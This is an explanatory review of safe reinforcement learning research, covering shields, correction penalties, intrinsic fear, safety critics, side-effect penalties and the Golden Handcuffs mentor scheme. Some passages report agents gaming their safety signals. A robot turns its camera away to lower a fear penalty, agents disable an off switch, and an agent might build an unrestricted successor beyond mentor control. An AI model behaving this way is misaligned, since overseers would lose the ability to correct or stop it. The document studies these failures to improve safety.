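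*Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Walter, Markgraf and colleagues, 2025) describes a mathematical version of this problem. The training method it uses calculates how a small change in each proposed action would affect the reward. If a shield turns many proposals into the same action, some of those changes have no effect, and the agent loses part of the information it learns from.

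Now suppose the agent earns more the sooner it reaches the wall and stops. It could learn exactly when to brake, or it could propose full speed at every step and leave the braking to the shield. The second policy is much simpler and earns about as much.

Oh and colleagues proved that this need not reduce performance. Their theorem concerns a perfect filter, which changes an action only if that action could take the system out of the largest control-invariant set. Such a filter never changes the actions of a safe policy, so the agent can still follow any safe policy. The filter also lets only safe actions through, so the agent and filter together always behave like some safe policy. Their best possible result is therefore the same as that of the best safe policy.

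Oh and colleagues conclude that designers should train and run agents with the most permissive filter available. On Safety Gymnasium tasks, they report no violations during training and final performance at least as good as that of unfiltered agents. But the theorem covers only what the agent and the filter do together, so an agent that always proposes full speed can satisfy it as well as one that brakes in time, even though the first would crash without the filter.

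When a controller repeatedly tries to cross a limit and the shield corrects it each time, the controller may move back and forth inefficiently, a problem engineers call chattering.

### Penalizing corrections

A designer can give the agent a reason to propose safe actions by subtracting reward whenever the shield corrects it. The agent then learns from the correction, before any accident happens. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues got their best results with a penalty equal to the square of the correction multiplied by a weight the designer chooses. If the car proposes to coast and the shield makes it brake at 4.9, the penalty is about 24 times that weight. If the car proposes to brake at 4, the penalty is only about 0.9 times the weight.

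Unlike a catastrophe penalty, a penalty for being corrected by the shield doesn't compete with the reward for going close to danger. The agent gains nothing by proposing an unsafe action, because the shield will change it. If the agent proposes the corrected action itself, it gets the same result without the penalty. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore expect an optimal agent never to need correcting. They add that in practice the result depends on the penalty's weight, and training might not produce such an agent.

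Even an optimal agent would have no reason to brake earlier than the shield requires, and if arriving sooner earns more, its best policy is to brake at the last moment the shield allows. So penalizing the shield's corrections can teach an agent where the limit is, but not to keep a margin from it.

Krasowski and colleagues measured the effect of a penalty. In simulation, they trained agents to balance a pendulum and to hold a drone in place despite disturbances. They used five versions of standard learning algorithms, with ten training runs for each combination of algorithm and shield, then tested the trained agents over 30 episodes. The shields prevented every violation in both tasks.

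Drone agents trained without a shield sometimes learned to avoid violations, but not reliably. Three of the five algorithms produced unshielded agents with violation rates of 0.94 to 0.96. An unshielded agent trained with a version of PPO had no violations in the final test, and it earned as much reward as the best shielded agent trained with the same algorithm.

The table shows how often two kinds of shield changed the trained drone agents' actions, for four of the algorithms.

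| Algorithm | Projection, no penalty | Projection, with penalty | Failsafe, no penalty | Failsafe, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, separate actions | 46% of steps | 2% | 41% | 1% |
| PPO, continuous actions | 47% | 44% | 27% | 8% |
| SAC | 52% | 49% | 17% | 4% |
| TD3 | 26% | 26% | 5% | 5% |

The penalty almost eliminated corrections for the first algorithm but had no effect for the last. With the fifth algorithm, DQN, it reduced corrections under projection from 12% of steps to none. On average, the penalty produced the highest rewards and the fewest corrections, although it slightly lowered rewards for continuous PPO with a failsafe controller.

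With no penalty, the shield also intervened less often when it replaced unsafe actions with random safe ones (2% to 23% of steps for the four algorithms in the table) than when it used projection (26% to 52%). One possible reason is that projection stays close to the action the agent chose, while a random replacement may be one it would never have chosen, which would act as a hidden penalty. Another is that projection moves the drone to the edge of the safe region, where the next action is more likely to need correcting.

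Agents relied on the shield most when the learning algorithm treated its corrected actions as if the agent had proposed them. With random replacement, the shield corrected the two PPO agents on 82% and 86% of steps. PPO is designed to learn from actions chosen by its current policy, but here the shield chose many of them. The same approach caused little trouble for algorithms that can learn from another policy's actions.

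These experiments only mildly test whether agents press against a shield, because both tasks reward holding still at a point inside the safe region. On the pendulum task, most trained agents needed no corrections even without a penalty. An agent that earned more reward near the edge of that region would have a stronger reason to stay there.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues compared training with and without a shield for a drone that had to follow a path, in simulation and with a real Crazyflie 2.0. A controller trained without the shield tracked the path poorly when it later flew with one. A controller trained with the shield and a penalty for the shield's corrections flew more smoothly and followed the path better. Training with the shield and starting every episode in a recoverable state also eliminated violations during training.

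Walter and colleagues explain that adding a shield only after training can cause trouble because the agent may have learned to rely on unsafe states. For example, if a delivery robot has learned only a route through a forbidden corridor, a shield that closes the corridor may leave it unable to reach its destination.

### What if someone removes the shield?

The reverse problem arises when an agent trains with a shield and later has to act without one. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues warn, citing three earlier papers, that an agent may become dependent on its filter and perform poorly without it. They suggest that penalizing the agent when the filter corrects it can reduce this dependence. Their own method assumes that the filter stays on, so they do not regard dependence as a problem for it. Other researchers try to phase the filter out during training.

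Krasowski and colleagues also kept the shield on when they tested their trained agents, so their results are only indirect evidence of what would happen without it. An agent that needs correcting on 46% of steps would probably take an unsafe action almost immediately. An agent that needs correcting on 1% of steps would have only a 13% chance of getting through 200 steps without an unsafe action, assuming its unsafe proposals were independent of each other.

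These figures are not crash rates, because a shield blocks any action after which its model cannot guarantee safety, and the agent might still recover from such an action. But the agent has never practised recovering, because the shield kept it out of every state that required it. A single unsafe action could put the car 25 metres from the wall at full speed, a situation that never came up in training.

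Some agents would probably behave much the same without the shield. On the drone task, the PPO agent with discrete actions needed almost no corrections when it was trained with random replacement and a penalty. A designer who plans to remove a shield can therefore use the correction rate to help judge whether the agent still needs it, as long as later conditions resemble those of the test.

### What the guarantee depends on

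A designer may not need the agent to be cautious if the shield will always be there. If the shield's model is correct, its guarantee holds whatever the agent is trying to do and however little it has learned about the hazard. This is true from the first step of training, when the agent may be acting almost at random. The shield blocks unsafe actions however large the reward for them, so it passes the third test, on trading safety for reward. It can also avoid unnecessary caution, as the method that corrected unsafe actions did in the winding-path experiment by Yun and colleagues.

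The guarantee requires the system to start in a state from which the shield can keep it safe. The model must also cover everything the system and its surroundings could do that affects safety, including the worst disturbance. Krasowski and colleagues note that hard guarantees are generally impossible if disturbances have no upper limit. If a wet road limits the car's braking to 4 metres per second every second, the car needs 50 metres to stop, and a shield that intervenes at 33 metres cannot prevent the crash.

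The shield also needs an estimate of the system's state with a known maximum error. Suppose it brakes only when the car reaches its calculated stopping distance from the wall, but the sensor overstates the distance to the wall by 2 metres. The car will hit the wall at about 5 metres per second. A designer who knows the error could be that large can prevent this by adding 2 metres to the stopping distance. An agent that kept its own margin might also have avoided the crash. So the most permissive shield, which Oh and colleagues recommend for performance, leaves the least room for errors in the model or the sensors.

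Computing the set of recoverable states is difficult too. One established method becomes impractical for systems with more than four state variables, and even the simplified drone had six. Lunardi, La Rocca and colleagues (2023), in *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set*, point out that engineers generally cannot compute control-invariant sets exactly for nonlinear systems, in which effects are not proportional to causes. Engineers use approximations instead, but the usual guarantee holds only if the set is exact.

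If the approximate set includes states from which the car cannot stop, the shield may let the car enter them. Leaving out some recoverable states is safer, but the car may then reach a point where every available action takes it outside the approximate set. The standard method then has no approved action, even though the car could still stop safely.

Lunardi and colleagues deal with this second problem by keeping the last plan that worked. While the robot follows it, a second computer works out how to bring the robot safely to rest from the end of that plan. On a simulated three-joint arm, this led to fewer violations than existing methods. The guarantee still assumes that the model is accurate, that there are no disturbances, and that the second computer finishes in time.

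A shield designed to account for every uncertainty may permit almost nothing. Krasowski and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that stands at the side of the road forever. In practice, designers often guarantee less, for instance that the vehicle will not cause a collision. This guarantee does not cover crashes that other drivers make unavoidable.

Finally, the guarantee covers only the accidents the designer listed, so a shield does badly on the second test, which concerns unlisted hazards. For example, a shield designed only to prevent collisions with walls will not stop a car from hitting a pedestrian.

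## Can an agent learn to fear a catastrophe before it happens?

A shield needs a model of the danger before the agent starts to act. If nobody can write one, the agent has to learn where the danger is from its own accidents, and then remember it. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, showed that a common type of agent often forgets. Once it has learned to avoid a catastrophe, it stops seeing examples of one, so its estimates drift and it eventually repeats the mistake.

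An agent in a very small world can keep a table with a separate value for each state, so updating one value leaves the others unchanged. A deep Q-network (DQN) instead uses one neural network to estimate the value of every action in every state, so training on some states also changes the estimates for others. The network usually learns from a replay buffer, a store of past experience. If the buffer holds the last 10,000 steps and the agent last crashed 10,001 steps ago, nothing in the buffer shows that crashing is bad, however large the penalty was.

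Keeping every experience does not solve the problem either. If 100 of a million stored steps lead to a crash, a random batch of 32 steps has only a 0.3% chance of including one. Lipton and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical self-driving car that has to hit pedestrians occasionally to retain what it learned about avoiding them.

The researchers built a very simple game to show the effect. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1, moves about 0.01 left or right at each step, and earns a reward equal to the position. If the player goes past either end, it falls and the episode ends. A player who starts at 0.5 and always moves right earns about 37 points before falling, while one who stays near 0.9 can earn about 0.9 per step indefinitely. The DQN quickly learned to stay on the hill, but with more training it switched to always moving right and kept falling off.

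### Adding a memory of danger

Lipton and colleagues developed their remedy, intrinsic fear, between 2016 and 2018. The designer only has to be able to recognise a catastrophe after it happens. Whenever one occurs, the program saves the last few states before it in a permanent store of dangerous states. The number of steps it goes back is called the fear radius. Earlier states from the same episode go into a store of safe ones.

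A second neural network, the fear model, learns to tell the two kinds of state apart. Its output F is a number between 0 and 1 that serves as the probability of a catastrophe within the fear radius. The training procedure multiplies F by a fear factor, λ, and subtracts the result from the value that the agent is learning to predict:

target = reward + best estimated value from the next state − λ × F(next state)

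The fear factor on the hill was 40. If the best estimated value from the next state is 60 wherever the agent stands, the target near the edge, where the reward is 0.95 and F is 0.9, is 0.95 + 60 − (40 × 0.9) = 24.95. A little further back, where the reward is 0.85 and F is 0.05, the target is 0.85 + 60 − (40 × 0.05) = 58.85. Standing further back reduces the fear penalty by 34 and the reward by only 0.1.

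The fear model still recognizes dangers after catastrophes become rare because half the examples in each training batch come from the store of dangerous states. Suppose this store holds 1,000 states, 50 of them from one stretch of road. The agent has since driven a million steps there without a crash, and these make up nearly all its safe records. A model trained on the records in proportion would estimate the danger there at about 0.005%. With half the examples from each store, the stretch supplies 5% of the dangerous examples and nearly all the safe ones, so a well-trained model would give it an F of about 0.05, or 5%. The plant operator grew more convinced with every quiet shift that a bad habit was harmless, but a million safe steps do not erase this model's fear. However, the method exaggerates rare dangers, so F is no longer a true probability.

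### How early does the warning have to come?

A warning is useful only if the agent still has time to act on it. The car in the shield example needs 33 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. If it chooses an action every half second, it covers 10 metres per step at that speed, so a fear radius of three steps reaches back only 30 metres. By the time the model labels a state as dangerous, the car can no longer stop in time. With a radius of five steps, the warning starts 50 metres away, and the car can stop.

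Lipton and colleagues ran into this problem with Cart-Pole, a standard task in which the agent moves a cart to balance a pole. With a short fear radius, some agents survived for millions of steps while others kept failing. In the failed runs, the fear model gave a warning for exactly the five moves before each catastrophe, when it was too late to recover. In the successful runs, it often gave values between 0.1 and 0.5. The researchers suspected that these intermediate values helped by letting the agent distinguish mild danger from certain disaster. They settled on a radius of 20.

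This is good evidence on the first of the four tests, whether resistance grows before the limit. It also supports the suggestion from remote flying that people respond to a signal that rises as they get closer to trouble. The agent with the late warning faced the same penalty for failing but had no gradual signal to follow.

On the hill, where a radius of 5 was enough, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. Showing an ordinary DQN its past catastrophes more often, without a danger zone around them, did not help.

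They then tested the agent on three Atari games. They counted each lost life as a catastrophe and used a radius of 5 and a fear factor of 0.5. In Asteroids, the fearful agent scored higher and lost fewer lives. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, an ordinary DQN that explored at random scored nothing in a few thousand episodes, while the fearful agent improved rapidly.

In Seaquest, a game about shooting fish from under water, the fearful agent scored more points than the ordinary one but lost lives about as often. Lipton and colleagues suggest that it may have been accepting catastrophes in return for reward. With these settings, even a perfect fear model would subtract only about 2.5 over the five steps before a lost life, at 0.5 each. A risky move would still be worthwhile if it gained the agent more than that deduction plus the value of the lost life. This kind of fear fails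 the third test because, like a catastrophe penalty, it is a fixed deduction that enough reward can outweigh.

### What does fear cost?

Subtracting fear changes what the agent is trying to maximize, so it could make the agent worse at its task. Lipton and colleagues proved a limit on the loss. If rewards are between 0 and 1, and an optimal policy is in the danger zone at most a fraction ε of the time, then

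average reward lost per step ≤ λ × ε

The proof starts with the original optimal policy, which loses at most λε per step to the fear penalty. The best policy under the new objective must score at least as high under that objective. Since the penalty can only lower a score, the new policy's actual reward is at least as high as its score, so it is at most λε per step below the original optimum.

With the Atari fear factor of 0.5 and an ε of 0.02, the loss is at most 0.01 per step. With the hill's factor of 40 and an ε of 0.03, the limit is 1.2, which is uninformative because no reward is higher than 1. So the theorem is useful only if the best policy rarely goes near danger, but in many tasks it goes there often. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a robot barber that earns more for a closer shave, but cuts the customer if it goes slightly closer than the best shave. A fearful barber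 would probably leave some stubble, which most customers would accept, but the theorem does not guarantee that the loss will be small, nor does it limit the number of cuts.

### Handing over control

Intrinsic fear lowers the value of dangerous states but still lets the agent enter them. Two methods from 2020 use a learned prediction of danger to restrict the agent's actions instead.

*Learning to be Safe* (2020) describes a safety critic, which estimates the probability that each action in each state will lead to failure. The critic calculates each estimate from its estimates for the next step, so it can account for a failure however many steps ahead it is. Suppose an action leads to immediate failure half the time, and otherwise to a state with a 10% chance of later failure. The critic should give it a risk of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.55. If the designer has set a limit of 0.2, the agent cannot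 choose that action.

The agent trains its critic first and then uses it while learning new tasks. On simulated control problems, it had substantially fewer failures during learning than earlier methods, and it performed better on one task. The method has a safety guarantee under standard assumptions, but the paper leaves open what to do when the critic has to evaluate situations unlike those it was trained on.

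*Recovery RL* (2020) uses two policies. The task policy is trained only to maximize reward. When a violation of the safety constraint becomes likely, a recovery policy takes over and steers the agent back to safety. The method learns where the dangerous zones are from data collected before the task policy starts training.

The researchers compared their method with five earlier ones that combine reward and safety in one policy. They used six simulated tasks, including handling objects and navigating from camera images, and a real robot that had to avoid obstacles. Their method traded violations against task successes 2 to 20 times more efficiently in simulation and 3 times more efficiently on the robot. These figures combine successes and violations, so the robot did not necessarily have a third as many accidents.

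Both methods do better than intrinsic fear on the third test because no reward can raise the limit on risk. But they work like a learned shield, so the agent has no incentive of its own to stay further from danger than the limit requires.

The critic also needs examples of the catastrophe to learn from. A robot can collect them by bumping into a few hundred soft obstacles, but an airline cannot crash planes to gather data, so it would have to rely on a simulator or on records of other people's accidents.

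### Fear as a separate system in people

Brains also seem to learn fear partly separately from how they learn to seek reward. In what psychologists call instrumental learning, an animal learns which action brings the best result. In Pavlovian learning, a place or signal comes to trigger a built-in reaction, such as pulling back, even when that is the wrong thing to do.

Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, built an agent with both systems. The instrumental system learns from rewards and punishments together, while the Pavlovian system learns only how much punishment to expect in each state. A weight ω, between 0 and 1, sets how much fear counts. In the simplest version, leaving aside any general preference for approaching,

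strength of withdrawing = (1 − ω) × instrumental value + ω × expected punishment

strength of approaching = (1 − ω) × instrumental value

Suppose approaching has an instrumental value of 0.8, withdrawing has 0.2, and the expected punishment is 1. If ω is 0.5, the strengths are 0.4 for approaching and 0.6 for withdrawing, so the agent will probably withdraw. If ω is 0.1, the strengths are 0.72 and 0.28, so the agent will probably approach.

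The researchers let ω rise and fall with the agent's uncertainty, which they measured as a running average of the size of its prediction errors. A new agent is often wrong, so fear influences it strongly at first and less as it learns.

The researchers tested this in a grid where reaching the goal was worth 1 and each painful square subtracted 0.1. With ω fixed at 0.5, agents suffered less pain than with 0.1 but took more steps to reach the goal. At 0.9 they did badly on both measures because they wandered without finding the goal. The agent with the flexible weight suffered almost as little pain as the one fixed at 0.5 and needed far fewer steps. The researchers tuned its settings separately for each grid, so they claim only that suitable settings exist.

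In another simulation, the agent started in a painful place and could choose not to move. Agents with constant fear often stayed there and kept getting hurt, while the flexible agent learned to leave.

Mahajan and colleagues looked for the same flexibility in people. They put 28 volunteers in a virtual-reality headset and showed them jellyfish of four colours, 240 times in all. Each time, the volunteer had to touch the jellyfish or pull back, and might get a painful electric shock. For two of the colours, the right choice avoided the shock 80% of the time throughout the experiment. For the other two, shocks came half the time whatever the volunteer did in the first half of the experiment, and the same 80% rule applied in the second half.

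The volunteers received 89 shocks each on average, fewer than the 120 expected from guessing. Simple measures of their choices and reaction times showed no statistically significant effect of fear. But a model with a flexible weight fitted these data better than one with a fixed weight, which modestly supports the theory. Uncertainty only fell during the experiment, so the results cannot show whether fear would regain its influence if the jellyfish became unpredictable again.

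The journal eLife published its reviews of *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* and judged the work important and its conclusion convincing. One reviewer had serious reservations, objecting that the simulations did not show that an ordinary agent with larger punishments would do any worse. The reviewer also found the jellyfish task very artificial, because nobody in real life would keep touching a stinging jellyfish. Mahajan and colleagues replied that they were not claiming a separate fear system was necessary, and that such a system might be the brain's way of making punishments count for more.

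The same reviewer objected that the agent is not strictly safe, since a large enough reward will still lead it to its death. For example, if the instrumental value of approaching rises from 0.8 to 2, the formula gives approaching a strength of 1.0 at an ω of 0.5, which exceeds the 0.6 for withdrawing. Another reviewer pointed out that the agent learned its withdrawal reactions in advance, by meeting a great deal of danger. In animals, evolution may have produced these reactions through many generations of exposure to danger.

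The flexible weight creates another problem when catastrophes are rare. With the settings for the first grid, the running average of prediction errors falls below 5% of its starting level after 50 accurate predictions in a row. In a plant where nothing has gone wrong for months, the agent would still expect punishment in certain states, but this would have almost no effect on its actions.

### Where does a fearful agent settle?

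The margin illustration can be used to compare fear with an ordinary catastrophe penalty. If crashes are rare, the chance of one within the fear radius is roughly the chance per step multiplied by the radius. If F is also an accurate probability, subtracting λ × F on every step reduces the agent's total reward by about as much, on average, as a single penalty of λ multiplied by the radius for each crash.

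A fear factor of 40 with a radius of 5 is equivalent to a penalty of 200, and the agent settles 1.84 units from the boundary. With a radius of 20, the equivalent penalty is 800, and the agent settles 2.54 units away. A higher reward for being close to the boundary shrinks these margins, as it does with the penalty.

So in this illustration, fear moves the agent back no further than a penalty of the same total size. Its advantage is that the agent receives it on every step. At a margin of 2.54, an agent with the ordinary penalty crashes about once in 1,600 steps and gets no warning between crashes. The fearful agent loses 0.5 on every step, and more as soon as it moves closer, so it is much more likely to find the right margin and stay there. A fear model that exaggerates rare dangers, as the method of Lipton and colleagues does, would keep the agent further back.

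All this depends on the fear model being accurate in the states the agent actually visits. Suppose 100 routes each have a true danger of 30%, and the model's estimates are off by about 10 percentage points in either direction. The lowest of the 100 estimates will typically be about 5%. An agent looking for a quick route with low predicted danger will tend to pick that one, because training favours routes whose danger the model underestimates.

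Lipton and colleagues proved that the reward lost through errors in the fear model shrinks as the model gets more examples. But the proof assumes that the examples come from the states the final policy visits. In an appendix, they add a term for how those states change as the agent learns, and this term can be large if the agent switches to a new route. If the new route is dangerous, the fear model will eventually be corrected, but only after the agent crashes there.

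The method also cannot prevent the first catastrophe of a given kind, because the store of dangerous states starts empty. It does somewhat better than a shield on the second test, about hazards nobody listed, because the designer does not have to work out how a collision might happen. The program labels whatever led up to it. But the agent will never learn to fear an event that nobody labels as a catastrophe.

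### A signal the learner cannot switch off

In the essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Gwern argues that pain protects people because they cannot turn it off. People can push through pain for a good enough reason, as when they get vaccinated or, in an extreme case, cut off a trapped hand. But the pain continues while they do it, and eventually makes them change their plans if the expected benefit never arrives.

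Pain is useful because it does not depend on the plan being right. Gwern illustrates this with someone running across hot sand to reach water. If people felt good whenever they carried out a sensible plan, the run would be pleasant. If there were no water, the runner would have no bodily signal that the plan was failing, and might keep going until the burns were crippling.

Some evidence comes from people who cannot feel pain because of leprosy or diabetes. Gwern recounts Paul Brand's account of years of attempts to build gloves and socks that would measure heat and pressure and warn the wearer of damage. Patients ignored the warnings when stopping was inconvenient. When the designers added electric shocks, some patients switched the device off before doing something dangerous and switched it back on afterwards.

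These are anecdotes, but they complicate the idea that a good warning could replace stakes. The patients had a warning and a great deal to lose, since they were damaging their own hands and feet, but they still went ahead. They lacked a warning that hurt and that they could not remove.

Unlike Brand's patients, a learning agent in an ordinary task cannot switch off its warning signal, because the training software calculates the fear penalty and none of the agent's actions can disable that software. But the agent may be able to change the fear model's input. Suppose the fear model uses images from a robot's camera, and the robot can turn the camera toward a blank wall while it carries on past a ledge. The estimated danger falls although the real danger has not changed, and the fear penalty drops as much as it would if the robot had backed away.

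## Can an agent be made wary of irreversible and unfamiliar situations?

A fear model learns from catastrophes, so it cannot help an agent that cannot recover from its first one. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called Heaven or Hell, in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can find out which is which only by trying one, and it cannot undo that choice.

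Most learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that an agent can recover from any mistake, for example because someone resets it after each attempt. Trying everything is safe only under that assumption. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) cites a proof that an agent guaranteed to learn the best policy in every possible environment must eventually try every sequence of actions, including those that destroy it.

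A designer can make the agent avoid irreversible states, from which it can never return to where it was, or situations unlike any it knows. Each approach needs information that the agent in Heaven or Hell does not have.

### Keeping a way back

In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) built an agent that explores while always trying to keep a route back to its starting point. They tested it on small grids where each square has a height from 1 to 5. The agent can drop any distance to a neighbouring square but can climb only one level at a time, and it sees only the heights of squares next to those it has visited. An ordinary explorer, which gets a bonus for uncovering new squares, soon drops into a pit and can't climb out.

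Their agent keeps a probability for each possible map. The designer sets a safety level, δ, and the agent may follow a policy only if its probability of getting home when recalled is at least δ. On one grid, the way back from a step east led through a square the agent had not seen. One of that square's five possible heights would block the return, so the step was safe with probability 0.8. With δ set to 1, the agent did not take the step.

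The agent also has to know the way back. Suppose the safe route back lies to the north on half of the possible maps and to the south on the other half, and a wrong turn is fatal. A safe route exists on every map, but any plan the agent picks has only a 50% chance of working.

Moldovan and Abbeel also simulated a rover exploring a real 2-by-1-kilometre area of Mars for 15,000 steps. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees. They measured how much it reduced uncertainty about the terrain.

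| Safety level δ | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) |
|---|---|
| No safety requirement | 3,214 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |

The rover with no safety requirement soon got stuck in a crater, so even a strict requirement made exploration more productive. Relaxing the requirement to 0.70 helped much more. A requirement of 1 ruled out exploration because no route was certain to lead back.

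The method's main weakness is excessive caution. Finding out whether any safe policy exists is NP-hard, so the agent uses a stricter condition that it can check quickly. In practice this roughly doubles the estimated risk. A designer willing to accept the 20% risk of the step east would have to set δ at about 0.6 for the agent to take that step. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) offers similar guarantees with less computation. Its agent starts from places known to be safe and expands outward cautiously.

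A way home protects the rover but not the things it drives over, unless the designer includes their condition in the definition of home.

### Penalizing lost options

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, looked for a penalty that would protect an agent's surroundings without a list of everything in them. One of their test grids has a box between the agent and its goal. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box into a corner, where it is permanently stuck. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box to the right and can push it back later.

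Some earlier methods train a second "reset" policy to return the agent to its starting state, and block actions that make the return too unlikely. In the box grid, this rule would forbid both routes, because neither lets the agent restore the exact starting arrangement. Even if it pushes the box right and then back, it ends up on the other side of the box. Krakovna and colleagues tested a method based on the same idea, which penalizes the agent for making a reference state hard to reach. Both routes received the maximum penalty, and the agent took the shorter one. The penalty is also the same whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred.

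Their own measure, relative reachability, counts how many options the agent has closed off:

penalty = average over all states of (loss in how easily the agent can reach that state)

The loss is relative to a baseline, such as what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. In an invented example, the grid has 100 possible arrangements of agent and box. Pushing the box right makes 10 of them unreachable, and pushing it into the corner makes 60 unreachable, so the penalties are 0.1 and 0.6. If the corner route is two steps shorter and each step loses the agent 1 point, the designer has to give the penalty a weight above 4 for the longer route to score higher. At a weight above 500, even the penalty for pushing right exceeds the 50 points for reaching the goal.

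The designer therefore has to set a penalty weight that is neither too low nor too high. Krakovna and colleagues intend a large enough reward to outweigh the penalty, because some tasks require irreversible actions, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette. So the method fails the third of the four tests by design, since it lets the agent give up options for reward at a fixed rate.

Attainable utility preservation, which Turner and colleagues published in 2019, replaces the list of states with a set of arbitrary goals. As Krakovna and colleagues describe it, the penalty is the average change in how well the agent could pursue each goal. Pushing the box into the corner would prevent the agent from achieving any goal that needs the box elsewhere, so the agent takes the longer route. But the penalty counts gains as well as losses, which can discourage the agent from making useful changes.

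Either measure can produce bad behavior if the designer picks the wrong baseline. In one grid, a conveyor belt carried a plate of sushi toward a hungry customer. When the baseline was the starting state, in which nobody had eaten the sushi, agents took the plate off the belt. In another grid, the agent earned 50 points for saving a vase from falling off a belt. When the baseline was a world where the agent never did anything, many agents collected the points and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase broke in that world.

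A baseline in which the agent skips only its latest action avoided both problems. However, Krakovna and colleagues point out that it would fail for a robot driving a car on a winding road. If the robot did nothing, the car would crash at the next bend and the coffee in it would spill, so the robot would receive no penalty for spilling the coffee itself.

Penalties for lost options can also undermine human control. One experiment placed agents in a grid with an off switch and penalized them for changes relative to what would have happened if they had done nothing. The agents disabled the switch when the penalty counted only lost options, but left it alone when the penalty also counted gained options, presumably because disabling the switch gives an agent more options.

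These experiments do not solve the problem of a fatal first mistake. The agents took random actions, less and less often, over 9,000 episodes to learn which states they could reach. They could push the box into the corner many times because every episode started afresh. They also had a perfect simulator of what would happen if they did nothing. The penalties define the things an agent should protect, but the agent still needs a safe way to learn which actions would destroy those things.

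### An agent with little to gain and much to lose

Ebtekar and Cohen designed an agent that treats novelty as a danger. Its real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but its model of the world allows for a reward of −L, for some large L. It learns from experience to expect rewards near the top of the range, so by its model a new scheme can raise its reward only slightly but might lower it a great deal. This resembles "golden handcuffs", a business term for pay so good that an employee is afraid to leave.

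Suppose L is 999 and the agent earns a steady 0.9 per step. A new scheme would pay 1 per step but has probability q of leading to −999 forever. Its expected value per step is

(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−999) = 1 − 1,000q

The scheme is better than the routine only if q is below 0.0001. If the worst imaginable reward were 0, the agent would accept any q up to 0.1, a thousand times the risk. An agent that is doing badly also accepts more risk. If the routine's reward is only 0.1, the agent accepts q up to 0.0009.

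The agent estimates q by Solomonoff induction, an idealized form of learning. It considers every program that could be producing its experience, and each extra bit of program length halves the program's starting weight. Suppose nobody has ever opened a certain valve. One program describes a world that works as usual until someone opens the valve, and then gives a reward of −999 forever. This program fits the agent's records exactly as well as the ordinary one does, so a million days with the valve shut do not lower its weight relative to the ordinary program's.

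The more briefly a program can describe the valve, the warier the agent is of opening it. If the extra clause takes 8 bits, its weight is about 1/256 of the ordinary program's. Leaving aside everything else the agent considers, opening the valve is then worth about 1 − 1,000/256, or −2.9, even if it would otherwise yield 1 per step. At 12 bits, opening it is worth about 0.76, still below the routine's 0.9. At 14 bits, it is worth about 0.94, so the agent opens the valve. The agent is therefore warier of simple, striking novelties than of ones that take a long description.

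Wariness alone would stop the agent from learning anything new, so it also has one or more mentors, which can be people or trusted programs. A mentor chooses the agent's actions whenever the agent's expected value is −1 or below. With L at 999, this happens whenever the agent puts the chance of a permanent −999 at 0.2% or more. Mentors also take over at random times, less and less often but for longer and longer stretches, so that the agent can learn from what they do.

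### What the Golden Handcuffs guarantee

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor nearly all the time. The number of steps on which its prospects are noticeably worse than the best mentor's grows no faster than about T^(2/3+ε) over the first T steps, where ε can be any small positive number. T^(2/3) is 1% of T when T is a million and 0.1% when T is a billion, but the bound also includes constants that could make it much larger.

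This result compares how well the agent and the mentor would do from whatever situation the agent has reached. An agent that had ruined everything would still meet the guarantee, because the mentor could do no better from there. Plaut and colleagues criticize guarantees of this type for that reason. Protection against ruin has to come from the second result.

That result concerns events that a short program could recognize in the agent's history. If L is large enough for the length of that program, the agent's own reward-maximizing policy never triggers such an event before a mentor has. Each extra bit in the program doubles the required L. If the event is a catastrophe and the mentors would never cause it, the agent won't cause it either. If the event happens for some other reason, the agent hands control to a mentor, who can shut it down.

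The proofs assume that the real world is one of the worlds the agent considers, and that real rewards never fall below 0. The safety result also assumes that the mentors are trustworthy. Most restrictively, the agent has to weigh every possible program, which no computer can do. Ebtekar and Cohen say a version limited to events a program can recognize quickly would still be very slow. They hope that neural networks approximate this kind of induction well enough for a practical version, but they report no experiments.

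They also acknowledge that the agent cannot tell good novelty from bad, so it cannot be the first to reach an achievement that is easy to describe and beyond all the mentors. More adventurous mentors would help, if someone could establish that they are safe. Even a careful mentor may take over after the agent has already made the situation dangerous. The agent might also build a successor without the same restrictions, and a mentor who takes over the original agent may be powerless to stop the successor.

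The mentors would also be busy for a long time. In the published schedule, the chance of a random handover at step t is t^(−1/3), and each handover lasts ln t/(6(1 − γ)) steps, where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.99, a mentor is in control about 70% of the time around step one million, 26% around step one billion and 4% around step one trillion. Ebtekar and Cohen are right that the share vanishes in the long run, but that would take longer than a human mentor's lifetime.

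### How rarely can an agent ask for help?

A simpler agent that asks for help only when it needs to can fail badly. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in the worst case, an agent that asks on a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if its mentor never would.

The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, and advice about one section reveals nothing about the others. Suppose there are 1,000 sections with two possible actions in each, and the agent has asked for help in very few of them. In the rest it has to guess, and it is wrong about half the time. Each wrong guess carries, on average, only a 0.025% chance of catastrophe. But over 100,000 steps the agent makes about 50,000 wrong guesses, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 4 in a million.

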